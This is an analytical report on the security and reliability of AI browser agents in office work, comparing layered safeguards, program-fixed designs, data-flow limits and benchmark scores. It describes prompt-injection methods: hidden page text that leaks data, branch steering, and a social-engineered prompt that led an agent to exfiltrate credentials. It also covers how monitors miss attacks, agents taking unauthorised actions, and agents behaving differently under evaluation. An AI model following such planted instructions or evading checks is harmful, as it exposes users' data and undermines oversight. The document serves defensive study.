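A hundred good price comparisons may be little evidence that an agent can safely place orders or handle medical records. Sensitive tasks can involve different websites, longer sequences of steps and stricter rules, and an agent's success rate varies a lot between kinds of task. A pilot without log-ins also gives attackers almost nothing to steal, so a lack of attacks doesn't show that the agent would resist one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that even purpose-built evaluations of agents' security currently "only partially capture real-world deployment conditions", and that agents may behave differently while being evaluated.

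Easy successes can also make people less careful. Anthropic found that newer users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that they were still watching. Interrupting works well for code because a programmer can usually restore the earlier version, but it is less useful for an order, which may be final before anyone reacts.

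Failures in a low-stakes pilot are a better guide to sensitive work than successes, although the objection is right that a successful pilot cannot show an agent is ready for such work. If an agent misreads prices on public pages, an office has good reason not to let it place orders. If staff stop checking its price comparisons within a month, they probably won't check its purchases for long either. A pilot can reveal both problems before they do much harm.

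An office that wants to expand its agent's work can change one condition at a time. After price comparisons, the clerk's agent might collect invoices from a single supplier through a view-only account. The office could first test it on a dummy account containing invented invoices and a harmless planted instruction, to see whether it follows the instruction. The Government of Canada likewise recommends testing agents with "actively adversarial content" in a controlled environment. Passing the test would justify access to that one supplier account, but the office would need new evidence before letting the agent pay an invoice.

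## The case for wider use behind layered defences

An office that adds one supplier account at a time will wait months for most of the savings from an agent. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic argue that organisations can let agents do much more now, provided several safeguards protect the user's accounts from attackers. None of the three claims that its safeguards are perfect. They treat hijacking as a kind of fraud, which businesses have never eliminated but have made rare and difficult enough to tolerate.

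### Hijacking as a kind of fraud

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective attacks now resemble a con artist's work more than crude commands, using a plausible pretext to make a routine request. It compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to get one, and some of them will succeed. The employer therefore continues to give refunds but limits how much the worker can refund and uses software to flag suspicious messages.

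The companies also point to what organisations lose by refusing agents. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* argues that as agents take over work that once needed a person or a team, organisations lose more by not using them, until adoption becomes the better choice, as long as developers can make the products safe. Berschadski (2026), writing for Google's Chrome Enterprise business in *Future Mode Part 2*, gives the example of finance staff who log in to many billing sites every month to fetch and reconcile invoices.

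In the earlier example, the clerk's agent saved $11.33 per price comparison. As a rough illustration, suppose that one run in 1,000 encounters an attack and that a successful attack costs $20,000. If half of the attacks succeed, they cost an average of $10 per run, which is nearly the whole saving. If safeguards reduce the success rate to 1%, the average cost falls to 20 cents per run.

The attack frequency and the $20,000 loss are both guesses, and the loss could be far larger in a signed-in session. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison with scams misleading. The comparison is weakest on scale, as Guardio's warning about millions of users suggests. All three companies sell agents and supply most of the evidence that their safeguards work.

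### Google's safeguards in Chrome

Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes Google's safeguards around the agent's loop of reading and acting. A Gemini model, called the planner, reads the page and proposes the next action. Because the planner reads text from strangers, Google assumes that an attacker may influence it. Google trains the model on known attacks and uses spotlighting, which directs the model to prefer instructions from the user and the system over anything on the page.

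Another model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal before the browser carries it out. The critic receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content, so text on a hostile page can't reach it directly. If it rejects an action, the planner gets feedback and tries again. After repeated rejections, the planner can return control to the user. Google took part of the idea from CaMeL, a Google DeepMind research system.

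Agent Origin Sets limit where the agent can work. An agent may have to read a recipe on one site and fill a shopping basket on another, so the full design keeps two lists of origins for each session:

- On read-only origins, the agent may take in content but not click or type.
- On read-writable origins, it may do both.

In Chrome, a gating function that receives no untrusted web content decides whether a site is relevant enough to join the list of permitted sites. Chrome doesn't send the model anything from other sites, even when their content appears inside a permitted page, as an advertisement might. Ordinary software restricts the web addresses the model generates to known public ones, because an address can carry private information to an attacker.

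While the planner works, a classifier scans every page for text intended to manipulate the agent. If it finds any, Chrome blocks actions based on that content. Parker acknowledges that the classifier can't flag everything.

The last safeguard requires the user to step in at certain points. Chrome checks a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical services, and asks the user before the agent opens one. It also asks before the agent signs in with Google's password manager, which never gives the model the password. Before a purchase, a payment or a message, the agent "will try to pause" and either get permission or ask the user to complete the step. This wording is weaker because it is harder for software to recognise every button that commits the user to something than to look up a bank on a list.

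### What runs now

Google launched with a simpler version of Origin Sets. When Parker wrote in December 2025, Chrome kept only the read-writable list, so it had no separate category for sites the agent could read but not change. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested Chrome with Gemini a few weeks later and found that it read embedded content from other origins, which the full design is supposed to hide. They mostly tested questions about a page rather than long tasks, so auto browse may have been stricter. They also found it unclear how Chrome decides that a site is relevant, and whether malicious content could influence the decision.

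In *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security*, Bawa (2026) reports that Google's team was tuning the safeguards based on real-world use and had built more sets of attacks to test them. In a June 2026 copy of Chromium (2025), the open-source code behind Chrome, the prompt for sensitive sites is on by default, but the confirmation of new origins is off. According to comments in the code, either Google's server or the user would give that confirmation. Google can change such defaults for groups of users, so the code doesn't prove which checks run on a particular computer.

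In August 2026, Berschadski still described the critic, the restriction to relevant sites and the stops as central to the design. According to Google's help page, the agent also aims to ask before submitting a form or modifying the user's data, and may leave the user to accept terms of service or create an account. Neither source mentions a separate list of read-only sites. An employer can reasonably expect the critic and the stops to be active, but shouldn't assume that Chrome hides irrelevant content from the agent.

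Businesses can buy a further layer of defence. Berschadski writes that Chrome Enterprise Premium applies a company's rules on data loss to agents as well as staff, so an employee's agent can't export data that the employee isn't allowed to export. This helps only if the company has already decided who should have access to what.

### The chair order behind these safeguards

Suppose one supplier's page contains hidden text meant to make the clerk's agent open the office's email and send a rival's quote to the supplier. The classifier may detect the text. If it doesn't, and the planner follows the text, the gating function should block access to email as unrelated to comparing chairs on public websites. The critic should reject the action for the same reason. If both fail, the agent should still need the clerk's approval before it sends a message.

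An attack that stays close to the task is harder to stop. The clerk has asked for bulk prices, so filling in the supplier's form is part of the agent's task. If the planted text gets the agent to include the rival's price in the comments field, the critic may classify the action as legitimate. The Origin Sets don't prevent it either, because both suppliers' sites are relevant, and the sets limit which sites the agent can use but not what it carries between permitted sites. The clerk would have to notice the extra sentence when the agent asks to submit the form.

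Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested five browsers in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* and found that agents sometimes carry data between sites even without an attacker. For example, a user may ask the agent to write a summary of a page in a text box on that page, and the agent may include private content embedded from another site. Their remedy, SOPGuard, labels data with its origin and prompts the user before the agent writes it to a different origin. It stopped all such transfers in their benchmark and added about 2% to 6% to the running time. However, many legitimate tasks would trigger the prompt in an office that compares suppliers all day.

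The safeguards are less effective against ordinary mistakes. If the agent overlooks a delivery charge, the critic can't correct it because it never receives the page that shows the charge. If the agent puts 400 chairs in the basket, the critic can catch the error only if the metadata includes the quantity. Either mistake may therefore go uncaught until it reaches the clerk at the buy button.

### OpenAI's automated attacker

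OpenAI tries to find weaknesses before criminals do. For Atlas, it trained a language model to attack its own browser agent through reinforcement learning, a method in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever succeeds. OpenAI describes a repeated cycle:

1. The attacker model proposes a piece of hostile text.
2. A simulator runs the browser agent against the text and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
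3. The attacker uses the record to revise the text and tries again, several times, before it settles on a final version.
4. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent to ignore the attacks that worked, and uses the records to improve its monitoring and other safeguards.

OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it sees the agent's full reasoning, which they don't get. The method also suits long attacks, in which the agent takes tens or even hundreds of steps before doing any harm. The attacker found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's tests with human attackers or in outside reports. In December 2025, OpenAI gave all Atlas users an agent trained against a new class of attacks found this way.

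OpenAI did not publish success rates from before and after this training, and it has since discontinued Atlas. A period without new findings may mean that the agent has improved or that the automated attacker cannot find the weaknesses that remain. Google runs automated attacks on Chrome too, but it also pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating serious breaches.

OpenAI adds a safeguard, Safe Url, for attacks that still succeed. It tries to detect when the agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer. OpenAI considers such limits necessary because filters that look for hostile text usually miss well-developed attacks. Recognising such an attack can be as hard as recognising a lie, and the filter often lacks the necessary context. This is a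 reason not to rely heavily on Chrome's classifier, or on any other check that only examines incoming text.

### Anthropic's paired checks

Anthropic checks both what its agent reads and what it is about to do. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, detectors called probes scan web pages and emails as they reach Claude. If a probe finds a likely attack, Claude receives a warning to treat the content with suspicion. A separate classifier then compares each action, such as opening a new website or typing into a page, with the user's request. A flagged action is either blocked or paused for the user's approval, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*. With this check in place, Anthropic now lets Claude act without asking about every action, although users can turn that off.

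The action check works the same way in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier is a Claude model. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the content the agent has read, so hostile text on a page can't influence it directly. Anthropic also removes the agent's explanations from the classifier's input, because a mistaken or hijacked agent might give persuasive reasons for a bad action.

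The classifier first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking, then reconsiders the flagged actions more carefully. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the quick decision alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full process wrongly blocked only 0.4%. However, the full process let through 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, compared with 1.8% for the quick decision alone. After three rejections in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code stops and asks the user.

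### Whether the safeguards fail together

Anthropic argues that its two checks "compound", because an attack has to get past both. How much they compound depends on whether they miss the same attacks. If three safeguards each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, one attack in 1,000 gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose that 50 of every 1,000 attacks can fool all three safeguards, and that each safeguard also misses 50 of the remaining 950, independently of the other two. Each safeguard still misses 100 attacks in 1,000, so testing it alone gives the same result as before. But about 50 attacks now get past all three instead of one. An attacker who finds one of those 50 can also keep using it.

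Safeguards built on similar models may well share weaknesses. Google built the critic with Gemini, the model it is meant to check, and Anthropic uses Claude to check Claude. Models from one family are probably trained on much of the same material and may misjudge the same situations. Keeping web content away from the checker removes one important cause of joint failure, because an attacker must then trick the agent into an action that the checker, which never read the hostile text, will also approve. Anthropic acknowledges that a hijacked agent may still get past its classifier.

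A different test by Anthropic suggests that an agent and the classifier checking it can misinterpret the user in the same way. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude Code had attempted actions the user had not authorised, and the classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. The sample is small and comes from programming, but office requests such as "sort out the chair order" are at least as vague.

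Every check that compares actions with the user's request also fails if the request is malicious. In an internal exercise in February 2026, Anthropic had a researcher trick an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt that looked like routine work. In 25 repeats of the prompt, Claude sent secret credentials to an outside address 24 times. Anthropic concluded that only limits on which files Claude could open and where it could send data would have stopped this.

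A safeguard's miss rate can also change with the attacks. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that its improved safeguards had cut successful attacks on its Opus 4.5 model from 8.0% to 1.4%. Against the stronger attacks in its current tests, the best safeguards from that month cut successful attacks only from 17.6% to 16.7%. The two tests differ in other ways, but multiplying the earlier miss rate by another safeguard's would have greatly overestimated their combined protection. It is safer to test the complete system against attacks, as Anthropic now does, and to repeat the test as attacks improve.

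Safeguards are more likely to fail independently if they work in different ways. Chrome's list of sensitive sites and its password manager don't depend on a model's output, so they would still work if the planner, the critic and the classifier all failed. But they would not stop the agent from disclosing one supplier's price to another, because neither supplier's site is on the list and the agent needs no password to fill in a public form.

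## The case for limits that hold even when the model is deceived

An ordinary software rule could keep one supplier's price out of every other supplier's form, even if a hostile page had completely fooled the agent. People who want such limits in place before any sensitive use agree with Gartner that nobody can guarantee a model will ignore a stranger's instructions, so they conclude that the guarantee has to come from outside the model.

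### A filter compared with a rule

If a filter stops 99% of attacks, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). But if the agent's browser has no access to the office's email, no text, however persuasive, can make the agent read it. A badly written rule or a software bug could still expose the email, but deceiving the model would not.

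Current filters also either miss many attacks or raise many false alarms. Wang and colleagues tested five filters on hostile and harmless web pages. One, BrowseSafe, missed 41% to 64% of the hostile pages, depending on the type of site. Another, WARD, missed at most 2% but flagged about a third of the harmless pages.

A written rule that relies on the agent's cooperation is not an enforced limit. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes a file in which a website states what agents may do there. For example, the file could let agents check for available seats but require human approval before they pay. This would guide well-behaved agents, but a deceived agent could ignore the file.

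### CaMeL fixes the plan first

CaMeL, the research system that influenced Chrome's critic, divides the work between two models and ordinary software. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, describe the design and adapt it to agents that operate a screen. It works as follows:

1. A planner model reads the user's request, but nothing from the web, and writes a complete program for the task.
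2. Ordinary software runs the program.
3. When a step needs information from a page, a separate model reads the page and returns a value, such as a price. This model has no tools and can't change the program.
4. Before the program passes a value to a tool, such as one that sends email, the software checks rules about where that data may go.

Text on a page can't add a step, because the program was complete before any model read the page, but it can still corrupt a value. The page might trick the reading model into returning the wrong price, which the program would then use. The data rules in step 4 limit the damage by, for example, allowing a supplier's quote into the comparison sheet but not into an email.

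The design is easiest to apply when every tool has a known effect. A tool called "send email" always sends an email, but a click can open a product, submit a purchase or delete a record, depending on the screen. Foerster and colleagues therefore had the planner write branches for the screens the agent might encounter. Their plans averaged 213 lines of code, compared with 52 for tasks with clearly defined tools. The researchers also left out the rules on data, which are hard to write for clicks.

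These long plans have a weakness that the researchers call branch steering. Hostile content can mislead the reading model about which existing branch applies or where to click, though it can't add a new branch. In one test, an advertisement imitating a cookie notice sent the agent to a site the attacker chose. The researchers tried two defences, checking the page's underlying code and using a second model to confirm what was on the screen, but attacks got past both.

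### Compiling the task into a program

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that web agents should avoid the screen where possible. They propose that an agent should "compile" a task by writing a program from the user's request and a list of functions for each website, such as searching a catalogue or placing an order. The list documents what each function does and what type of data it accepts. A restricted interpreter then runs the program, which may call a model to interpret a review, but that model can only return data in a format the program specifies.

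Suppose three suppliers offered complete and reliable functions of this kind. For the 40 chairs, the agent might write this program before it opened any supplier's website:

1. Get the price, delivery charge and delivery date of the requested chair from each supplier.
2. Discard offers that are over the budget or too late.
3. Select the offer with the lowest total.
4. Put 40 of those chairs in that supplier's basket, with the office's address and an empty comments field.
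5. Show the clerk the basket, and submit the order if the clerk approves.

The table shows how this program would respond to several problems.

| On the supplier's website | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Text telling the agent to email a rival's quote to the supplier | No effect | The program has no step that opens or sends email |
| Text telling the agent to put the rival's price in the comments | No effect | The program leaves the field empty |
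| Text telling the agent to order 400 chairs | No effect | The quantity comes from the clerk's request |
| Text that tricks the reading model into reporting too low a price | The wrong supplier may win | A false price is still a valid number |
| Chairs sold in packs of four | The basket may contain 160 chairs | The program assumed that the quantity field counts single chairs |
| A notice that the chair is out of production | The program stops | It has no step for choosing a substitute |

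The attack through the comments field, which could get past Chrome's critic and Origin Sets, fails here because no model reads the page and then chooses what to write in the field. The false price and the packs of four remain problems. The program could catch many such errors by comparing the basket's total with the original offer, but only if its author thought of that check in advance.

### Rules on what the browser sends

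Other researchers let the agent plan as it goes and restrict the browser instead. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) explain in *ceLLMate* why rules about clicks are easy to get around. When they barred an agent from going directly to a website, it could still get there by clicking on a search engine result.

The ceLLMate sandbox checks the requests that the browser sends to websites. A request to view a basket differs from a request to place an order, wherever the button is on the screen. The website's owner publishes a map of what each request means, and the owner or another trusted party writes rules based on it. In an example for Amazon, the agent may view the basket freely but place only one order, below a set amount.

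Before the task begins, a model selects the rules the task needs. It receives the user's request and the available rules but no web content, and it chose correctly in more than 94% of test cases. The user confirms the selection, which then stays fixed until the user changes it.

ceLLMate depends on websites supplying accurate maps. Where a map is incomplete, the agent has the same freedom as before. The sandbox also doesn't track where data came from, so if the rules allow the clerk's agent to submit a supplier's quote form, they don't stop it from including a rival's price. The two approaches could work together, with a fixed program controlling the steps and a sandbox checking each request.

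### Google's proposal for restricted sessions

In November 2026, Google engineers proposed limits for agents that control the browser through WebDriver BiDi, a protocol originally meant for automated software testing. Europa Press's *Google propone un sistema de permisos en Chrome para restringir las acciones* (2026) reports that the protocol assumes complete trust and gives the controlling software almost unlimited power over the browser.

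Under the proposal, an agent would begin a restricted session with default permissions only and would have to request any others. An access control list would fix three things:

- which origins the agent may visit
- which commands it may send to the browser
- which events, or notifications from the browser, it may receive

These permissions could cover the whole session or only certain tabs. The browser could mark the tabs an AI is controlling, and the user could withdraw permissions, pause the session or stop the agent. The restriction on sites resembles Google's Agent Origin Sets, but the engineers want the new system to work across browsers. *谷歌拟给浏览器AI加道“权限锁* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the example of an agent that may browse a shop but not open an external payment site. It adds that Google has not decided whether to include the system in Chrome.

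The proposal has a serious gap, according to its documents. If an agent has permission to click on a page, the system can't distinguish an ordinary button from one that deletes information. An agent that collects invoices from a supplier's account could also click the button that cancels an order. ceLLMate could distinguish the two actions because they send different requests, but only if the supplier had published a map. An account that can only view invoices would be a simpler solution, since the supplier's server would reject the cancellation.

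### SOPBench and data that moves between sites

Neither ceLLMate nor a list of permitted sites controls what information an agent carries from one permitted site to another. Wang and colleagues built SOPBench to measure how often agents break the same-origin policy in this way.

The benchmark pairs ten categories of source pages, which contain private data, with five categories of destination pages, where a leak could do harm, making 50 combinations. The sources include banks, email, insurers, pharmacies and recruitment portals. The destinations are X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. The researchers had GPT-5.4 generate most of the pages to avoid using real people's data, and added a few saved copies of real pages.

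In the main test, the user first asks the agent to do something with private data on a source page, then gives it an ordinary task on a destination page, such as replying to a comment. An attacker has planted text on the destination page to get the agent to post the private data there. A run counts as a violation only if the agent writes exactly the data the attacker wanted.

Wang and colleagues ran the three open-source browsers 100 times on each combination. They had to operate Comet and ChatGPT Atlas by hand and ran each only three times per combination. In total, the published results show that Atlas broke the policy in 99 of 150 runs. Comet broke it in 92 of 150 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 100 of 150 with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

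Leak rates varied widely by destination. With GPT-5.4, the open-source browser BrowserOS leaked data to Google Forms in every run for nine of the ten source categories. For Reddit, the rates ranged from 3% to 42%, and rose to between 31% and 73% when an automated attacker refined the planted text. These attack success rates don't show how often users lose data in practice, because every destination page in the test was hostile and the agent had just handled the data the attacker wanted.

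In a smaller test without an attacker, the user asked BrowserOS to summarise a page that embedded private content from another site. BrowserOS copied private data between the sites in every run. The researchers saw no violations when the agent visited the two pages one after the other without planted text.

The SOPGuard defence stopped every violation in the benchmark by checking the origin labels on data before the agent writes it. Data that the agent derives must also carry labels, so an average of several prices inherits the labels of every price.

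SOPGuard is not a fully enforced limit, however, because the model judges which earlier data a new result depends on. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 were very accurate at this, and their labels overlapped with those assigned by people by at least 0.955 on a scale from 0 to 1. But attackers can write text meant to influence the judgement, and the violation rate rose slightly when the researchers refined attacks to do that. Labelling every result with every site the agent has visited would remove the model from the decision, but it would also produce many false alarms. For example, an agent that had opened the office's email in the morning would need approval to write anything on another site all afternoon.

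### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's "Rule of Two" allows an agent only two of three abilities in one session: reading untrusted input, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and making changes or communicating externally. It does not require tracking data. A task that needs all three abilities requires human supervision or another reliable check. A browser agent in a signed-in session normally has all three. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats an agent's inputs, access and actions as separate design choices, and finds that more flexibility in any of them gives attackers more opportunities.

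The office could follow the rule by splitting the chair order between two separate sessions. The first, with no access to accounts, would read the suppliers' pages and reviews and choose a chair. The second would sign in to the supplier's account and order it, without opening reviews or other text from strangers. The clerk should pass on only a product number and a quantity, because a written summary from the first session could contain a hostile instruction.

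The rule is easy to check, but some of the pairs of abilities it permits can still be unsafe. An agent with no access to private data could still flood suppliers with false requests in the office's name if it followed instructions on a malicious page. The rule limits how much harm an attack can do, but the office still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### How much usefulness the limits cost

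The main objection to strict limits is that they stop agents from doing what makes them useful. CaMeL, for example, prevents an agent from changing its plan after seeing a page.

Foerster and colleagues measured how much a fixed plan reduces an agent's success on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks in browsers, office software and other programs. They took 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without restrictions. With a fixed plan, it solved 31 of them (28%) on the first attempt and 62 (57%) in at least one of five attempts. The paper's headline figure is 57%, which is relevant to tasks such as price comparison, where a user can run the agent five times and choose the best result. The 28% figure is more relevant to a purchase, because a user can't place five orders and keep only the one that worked.

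The comparison probably overstates the loss somewhat, because the unrestricted agent might also have failed some of the same tasks on a second try. The results also depended mainly on the planner, and newer models should write better plans. The paper reports that a small open-source model did up to 19% better with a fixed plan when allowed three attempts. On first attempts, however, it solved 51 of 339 tasks with a fixed plan and 60 without one.

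An agent with a fixed plan used 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and developers pay for) as an unrestricted agent. Fides, a related design from Microsoft, calls the planner after every step but hides untrusted results from it. It used 29.6 times as many tokens in the same study and was no more successful.

Narrower limits have much smaller drawbacks. ceLLMate blocked the attacks in a benchmark called WASP while increasing response times by 7.25% to 15%. With SOPGuard, none of the average scores on four tests of usefulness fell by more than 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both let the agent change its plan as it reads, which keeps it flexible but also lets hostile text redirect it to other actions the rules allow.

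Piet and colleagues argue that websites are a bigger obstacle than fixed plans. Six annotators judged whether someone could write a complete program in advance for each of the 860 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites. They concluded that 81% needed no model while the program ran, and that the other 19% needed one only to interpret data, for example to decide whether a review was negative. They found no task that required a new plan along the way.

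These figures are an upper limit because the annotators assumed that every website offered complete and reliable functions, and nobody ran an agent on the tasks. For the benchmark's discussion forum, existing functions support only 33% of the tasks. Developers can write the missing functions, but they have to maintain them as the site changes, and hostile text on the site could corrupt functions that a model helps to write.

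Websites may start to provide more of these functions through WebMCP, a proposed standard that lets a site offer functions and forms directly to agents in the browser. Google began trials in Chrome 149, according to InfoQ's *WebMCP Standard Proposal for Agentic Web Actuation Now Available in Chrome* (2026). The proposal was still a draft in September, and Nabors (2026) notes in *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* that it isn't yet on the path to becoming an official web standard.

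Better functions alone won't stop prompt injection. Chrome's own guidance warns that attackers can manipulate agents through WebMCP tools (Montti, 2026, *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns*). A function that fetches reviews may work perfectly and still return a review that contains an instruction to buy something. Settling the program's steps before the review arrives protects against this.

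Programs also fail where an ordinary agent would adapt. If the clerk types "furnture", a program may search for exactly that word, find nothing and stop, while an ordinary agent would probably notice the mistake and search again. And if the user asks an agent to read the day's emails and carry out the requests in them, no program can be complete in advance, because the steps depend on the emails.

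The loss is therefore smallest for repetitive work on a few known websites, such as collecting monthly invoices. The office can write and test that program once, then reuse it. Unfamiliar websites and open-ended research still suit an ordinary agent better, preferably one without access to accounts.

An office that uses a fixed program must also plan for the program failing. Piet and colleagues warn against silently handing the task to an unrestricted agent, because hostile text could then redirect the agent again. If the chair is out of production, the program should stop and tell the clerk, who can choose a substitute and have the agent write a new program. An agent could look for alternatives, but only with read-only access and after the clerk has agreed.

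## How reliably agents complete different kinds of web task

A browser agent can order the wrong chair even if none of the pages it reads are deceptive. Enforced limits may not prevent this, because the order can comply with every rule. In the best published results as of December 2026, agents complete more than 90% of tasks in a test that mostly involves finding things on live websites, but only about half of a set of harder everyday tasks. Results for tasks that end in an order or an application are older and worse. In April, the best of eight models completed a third of them.

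### The best published scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for deciding whether an agent succeeded. The table below lists the best published scores on seven benchmarks. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *CAP* (2026) each introduced a benchmark and are the sources for those three scores. The Online-Mind2Web score comes from results collected by Steel, which provides browsers for AI agents. The two OSWorld scores come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) and *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), and the WebArena-Verified score comes from a short article by Aigazine.

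| Benchmark | Tasks | Judge | Best published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 tasks on 136 live websites, mostly finding information | People, a standard AI judge or the developer's own AI judge | 97.0%, Browser Use Cloud |
| EverydayBench | 77 assignments on the live web, such as choosing a product or planning a trip | GPT-5.4, helped by software checks | 54.5%, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 (November) |
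| ClawBench | 153 orders, bookings, applications and similar tasks on 144 live websites | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (April) |
| CAP | Long tasks, each across 2 to 14 websites | A checklist on which every item counts | 8.0%, Manus (August) |
| WebArena-Verified | Tasks on simulated websites | Software | 67.3%, GPT-5.4 |
| OSWorld-Verified | Tasks in browsers, office software and other programs | Software | 90.2%, Intelligence-Indeed Agent (July) |
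| OSWorld 2.0 | Long workflows in simulated websites and professional software | Software, with partial credit | 77.9%, Claude Fable 5.1 (September) |

Some of these scores probably underestimate current agents, because the models have improved quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, compared with 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. By November, Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 53.9% and Claude Fable 5.2 51.4%, according to Vonk's *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's measurements. The ClawBench result in particular is out of date, because developers have since replaced all the leading models in that test.

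The choice of judge can change a score by more than the gap between competing products. On Online-Mind2Web, human judges passed 78.7% of the runs by Yutori's own agent, Navigator, but the benchmark's standard AI judge passed 64.7%. For Claude 4.5, human judges passed 55.0% and the AI judge passed 59.3%. Browser Use's 97.0% comes from a judge the company built. The highest score for which a developer has published every run is 90.5%, from a system using Claude Opus 4.6.

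AI judges are not always lenient, even when scoring their own runs. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged its own runs on ClawBench, it passed 33.3% of them, while human reviewers passed 34.6%. Huang and colleagues compared their AI judge with two people. The judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other when scoring the finished work, but somewhat less well when checking whether a web page supported a claim.

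### Finding information and submitting it

GPT-5.4 scored 93% on Online-Mind2Web, which Zhang and colleagues classify as read-only, and 6.5% on ClawBench. Every ClawBench task ends in a write action, such as buying something, booking an appointment or applying for a job. The agent works on the real website, and software intercepts the final request before it can place the order or send the application.

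That gap exaggerates how much harder it is for agents to write than to read. The two tests used different software to connect the model to the browser. Many ClawBench runs also failed because the website blocked the agent as a suspected bot, or the model refused a harmless request or stopped before the last step. Zhang and colleagues count stopping as a failure, but an office that wants a clerk, rather than the agent, to press the buy button would consider it correct. So a 33% success rate doesn't mean the agent would place a wrong order two times out of three.

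Agents can operate ordinary web forms when nothing blocks them. In *FP-Agent* (2026), researchers built their own test pages for booking a flight, filling a shopping basket and replying in a forum. Every agent they tested completed all three tasks, usually within three minutes. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that on live websites, an agent may fail either because it could not do the task or because the site did not allow it. A better model may not help if the site blocks agents.

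Read tasks can also be hard. EverydayBench consists largely of looking things up, comparing options and making plans. In one task, the agent has to recommend one to three studio flats to rent, calculate their monthly and moving-in costs correctly, and cite each property's own listing for the rent. To pass, it needs an overall score of at least 85% and no seriously incomplete part. The two best models passed 42 of the 77 tasks. Even the high-scoring systems lost more points on research than in any other category, often because they claimed more than the cited page supported.

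The best model also depended on the kind of task. GPT-5.6 Sol led on lookups, Fable 5.1 led on planning, and Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 tied on comparisons. Results varied with the effort setting too, which controls how much computation a model uses. GPT-6 Sol passed 30% of tasks at its lowest setting and 45% at its highest, so an office that tests an agent at one setting and then switches to a lower one may get noticeably worse work.

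### Short and long tasks

Longer tasks give an agent more opportunities to fail. Online-Mind2Web, from Ohio State University's NLP group, sorts tasks by how many steps a person needed. An older Claude agent completed 90.4% of tasks with up to five steps, 49.0% of those with six to ten, and 32.4% of those with more. Current agents do far better overall, but they still do worse on long workflows. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% on OSWorld-Verified and 66.1% on OSWorld 2.0, which has longer tasks.

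The second figure includes partial credit, which OSWorld 2.0 gives for unfinished tasks, so Fable 5 completed at most 66.1% of the tasks in full, and probably fewer. Partial credit is a useful measure of progress, but a partly finished task may be of no use to the user. For example, an agent could find the right office chairs and add them to the basket, but then send them to the wrong address.

Comparisons between the leaders on OSWorld 2.0 are also uncertain. Yutori lists Fable 5.1 at 77.9% and GPT-6 Astra at 72.6%, but OpenAI notes that Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 used modified tasks and grading. Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task. Scores also depend on the step limit. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 20.3% with a limit of 150 steps and 49.1% with 500.

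CAP has the lowest scores, but people also find it very hard. Its tasks require an average of seven complex actions and four difficult judgements about what is on the screen, and missing a single requirement fails the task. People given about an hour fully completed only 10.0% of the tasks, while the best agent completed 8.0%. The agents generally had more trouble perceiving the page correctly than acting on it.

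### From one success to ten in a row

An office that collects invoices every month needs an agent that succeeds every time. If each run independently has a 95% chance of success, the chance that ten runs in a row all succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

| Success rate per run | Chance of 10 runs without a failure | Chance of 50 runs without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
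| 97% | 74% | 22% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

Real failures are often not independent. Suppose an agent averages 95% because it always succeeds on 19 websites and always fails on a twentieth. If the office picks one of the 20 at random and uses only that one, it has a 95% chance of ten successes in a row. With an average success rate of 95% across tasks, the chance of repeating a randomly chosen task ten times without a failure therefore ranges from about 60%, if every task has the same success rate and failures are independent, to 95%, if the same tasks fail every time. Consistent failures are also easier to work around, because the office will soon notice which supplier's website causes them.

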